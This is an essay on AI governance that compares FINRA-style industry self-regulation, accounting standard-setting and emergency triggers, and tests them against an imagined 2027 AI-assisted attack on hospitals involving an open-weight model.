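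Nguyen and colleagues propose a more practical remedy, which is to let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Separating the funding this way would probably do more than changing the number of board seats. The oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety had separate funding, but it was still part of the American Petroleum Institute, a lobbying organisation.

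Antitrust law limits what the companies can do on their own. Publishing a common test is probably safe, but three competitors would take a much larger legal risk if they agreed to delay their products or wrote standards that cheaper open-weight rivals could not meet. FINRA avoids the problem because Congress authorised its system. As a temporary solution, Thomas suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a law meant for mobilising industry. Such an agreement can exempt its participants from antitrust liability without a new statute, but the president would have to support it.

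### Who controls the controller

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The Federal Reserve is the only exception, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Any federal AI regulator would therefore answer to the White House. On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, which Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, treats as a warning about how an AI agency would operate. He adds that the Treasury's plan would have the new body report to a Treasury official, whereas Bloomberg had named the SEC. The ruling may make that difference matter less.

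Gadinis prefers the way accountants set their standards. In 1973 the profession's own bodies founded an international committee in London, which operated for 25 years as a sort of club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its members worked full time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the system but not the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

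Some of what an AI enforcement body would need already exists. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, and outsiders test some models before release. California had just registered inspectors when Gadinis was writing, but they had no common written standard, which an independent board could supply.

Accounting also took 28 years to move from a club to an independent board, and the change came after a government agency withheld something the accountants wanted. Companies follow the standards because the law in those 140 places requires it. So accounting is a good model for who should write AI standards, but it leaves open who would make developers obey them.

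Thomas answers the political objection differently, by making the private body's board independent. Only the board could remove its members, and they would serve staggered terms of more than four years, so a new president couldn't replace them all. But the supervisor in Thomas's proposal could veto candidates for the board and edit the body's rules. A determined White House could still influence the body this way, though more slowly and publicly than through the phone calls and orders of June.

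These powers exist because the Constitution requires a public body to have final authority, as with FINRA and the grid. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this undermines the idea, because more government control brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. It cites FINRA's history. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas said the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, after the exchanges' shortcomings became clear, and the SEC now reviews much of what the private bodies do.

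Cato proposes several smaller bodies, each under an agency with existing expertise in the subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one for biological risks to the health department, while CAISI would set minimum standards for both. The government would keep the power to impose fines and bans. However, an attack on hospitals using a general-purpose model would not clearly belong to either agency, and they might spend the first week of the response deciding which of them was in charge.

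### Whether finance is a fair model

Thomas argues that finance and AI have similar problems. In both, companies know much more than officials, products change quickly, and cautious companies lose out to competitors. An AI enforcement body would have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has thousands, so it would be harder for a fraudster like Bernie Madoff to go unnoticed. But each member would be far more powerful than a typical broker.

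Nguyen and colleagues identify two differences that seem more serious. First, FINRA's inspectors have never discovered a national security secret, while an AI tester might find a new way to break into banks. A body with early access to every leading model would also be among the world's most attractive targets for spies. Second, an inspector can check whether a broker has the money it is supposed to, but there is no agreed way to establish that a model is safe, and a model can change after the test.

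Open weights are another difference between AI and the securities industry. FINRA's most severe penalty is to shut a firm out of the American market, which leaves a broker with no customers. Someone who publishes weights may not need American customers, and the people who misuse the weights would not be members of the enforcement body.

### Triggers, mandates and model texts

Others, including Chatham House, want governments to prepare for the emergency itself by agreeing in advance on triggers, mandates and model texts. A trigger is a condition that starts the response, such as a certain number of deaths. A mandate sets out who may act and what they may do. A model text is a law, order or agreement drafted in advance, so that it needs only a few details and a vote.

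Triggers for emergency powers are harder to write than they look. July's FRONTIER Act, for example, tied its emergency power to a number of deaths and injuries or an amount of damage. In the hospital attack imagined for January 2027, patients would die because of delays, and it might take weeks to separate those deaths from the ones that would have happened anyway, so a trigger that depended on a confirmed count could go off too late. A trigger based on the number of hospitals that had lost their computers could go off the same day, but it would also produce more false alarms, which matters if the response includes taking useful models offline.

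The trigger shouldn't require proof that AI was involved either, at least for the first steps. Officials could act on suspicion to preserve evidence and question developers, and wait for better evidence before restricting a model.

Mandates probably save the most time, as the quick order after the Colonial Pipeline attack showed. Without a mandate, a model text still has to pass Congress, where the widely supported text for the electric grid stalled for years. But preparing the text takes little work, and it can be revised each year as AI models improve.

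### What can start now and what needs a law

Much of a future regulator's work can begin voluntarily. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, already test models, and could test each important open-weight model on the day of its release. They would need to include versions with the safeguards removed, since attackers would use those. Testers do not need the developer's permission, which is one of the few advantages that open weights give a regulator.

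The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has published an early plan for sharing information about AI incidents. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes a confidential system that would collect reports of incidents and near misses, warn affected organisations and look for recurring failures. The system is designed for learning rather than punishment. A confidential reporting system in offshore drilling suggests that companies will take part, but individual workers may not report incidents unless the law protects them.

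Preparing staff takes longer than preparing rules. Nguyen and colleagues say the scarcest resource is people who can test the most advanced models in a scientifically valid way, and most of them work for AI companies. Thomas proposes borrowing engineers from developers to help draft rules, while keeping permanent staff who are independent of any one company. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the industry body before they could approve a model. A voluntary body could start training and certifying these officers now.

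Federal agencies could also refuse to buy from developers that did not meet standards CAISI had approved. That would penalize companies with large government contracts but would not affect developers without them, including most of those in China.

An enforcement body would need a statute to make every leading developer join, to fine developers that break the rules, and to get a lasting exemption from antitrust law. It would also need one for any general power over the sites that host model weights and the companies that rent out computers. These are the provisions that would bind an unwilling company, and they failed to get through the White House or Congress in 2026.

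### The first 90 days after an attack

The table applies these parts to the imagined attack on several dozen hospitals, in which police did not find the model until April, about 90 days later.

| Part | Needs a law? | Change in the first 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of published models | No | Officials know from the start which open-weight models could have done it |
| Shared incident reports | No, though a duty to report would help | Closed-model providers compare refused requests within days |
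| Trained staff | No | A team is ready to examine seized computers and advise hospitals |
| Draft rules and triggers | No, but a law must give them force | Officials argue over details, not over where to begin |
| Compulsory membership | Yes | American developers must hand over records and send experts |
| Penalties | Yes | Companies that delay or conceal information can be fined |
| Power over hosts and computer rental | Yes | Officials can order copies removed and customers checked |

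Incident reporting might make the most difference. In the imagined case, the providers of closed models learned only after the arrest that they had turned the attackers away. If they had been sharing reports, they could have noticed in the first week that several of them had recently refused requests about the same hospital systems. That would have raised the possibility of a downloaded model in January, while hospitals and the police were still deciding what evidence to keep. It would not have identified the attackers, since curious students and security staff make such requests too.

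Test results would then help narrow the search. If CAISI had already tried the same tasks on other models, the results could also rebut the developer's likely defence that another model would have served equally well. Running those tests afterwards would take weeks and look less impartial.

The legal powers add less in this period than one might expect. Hugging Face would remove the model on request, as it did in the imagined case, and large American rental companies would probably cooperate after a deadly attack. A legal order matters for hosts that ignore a request, but many of them would be abroad. Penalties work mainly before an attack, by giving companies a reason to prepare. Very few investigations would have reached the penalty stage by day 90.

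None of this would produce a general release rule within 90 days unless Congress had already passed a law that officials could activate. Preparation would more likely allow lawmakers to debate good evidence in April, when they would otherwise be starting to collect it.

### How a body built for closed models could fail

Suppose SAFA opens in early 2027 along the lines its founders have discussed, and the hospital attack comes a few months later. Its members could quickly search their own records and block suspicious accounts. But the model's developer would not be a member, and SAFA would have no contract with it, no early access to its models and perhaps no one there to call.

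Most of the remedies in the FINRA-style plans would also be useless against a downloaded model, which the body could not suspend. Hassabis expects developers to work with the standards body on serious weaknesses found after release. This makes sense for a hosted model, but it would not change the attackers' copy of an open-weight model.

A body run by companies that sell access to closed models would also struggle to be trusted. If it responded to the attack by recommending limits on open weights, it would be asking the government to restrict its members' cheapest competitors, so the recommendation might persuade nobody even if it were right. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board, which would help if they joined before the crisis and had a real say in the tests.

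Thomas's proposal gives more attention to open-weight models than the others do. Companies that deploy these models in the United States would answer directly to the government supervisor. The supervisor could test models at public expense and keep a register of those it approved, and companies could use only open-weight models on the register. They would also have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened a model's safeguards or made it more dangerous by fine-tuning it.

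This would keep risky models out of many American businesses, but criminals would ignore the register. It could also hinder people defending against attacks. Under Thomas's scheme, Hugging Face's staff could have used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in only if the supervisor had already approved the model. A security team that adapted an open model to look for flaws in its own network might be unable to sign the declaration. The supervisor would need an exception for defenders and a way to grant it quickly during an attack.

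The membership threshold also has a gap, because a count of training calculations could miss gains in hacking skill like those of GLM-5.3. Thomas wants to replace the threshold with a test of what models can do. That would suit open weights better, because it matters most what someone can do with the file after downloading it.

Two parts of the 2026 plans would still be useful in such a crisis, although neither is mainly about release. Anthropic recommends public and private spending to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". That would help the hospitals whichever model the attackers had used. Thomas's levy on computing providers is meant to raise money, but it might also help the investigators, because to collect it the body would need an up-to-date list of the companies that rent out the machines large models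 run on and a responsive contact at each.
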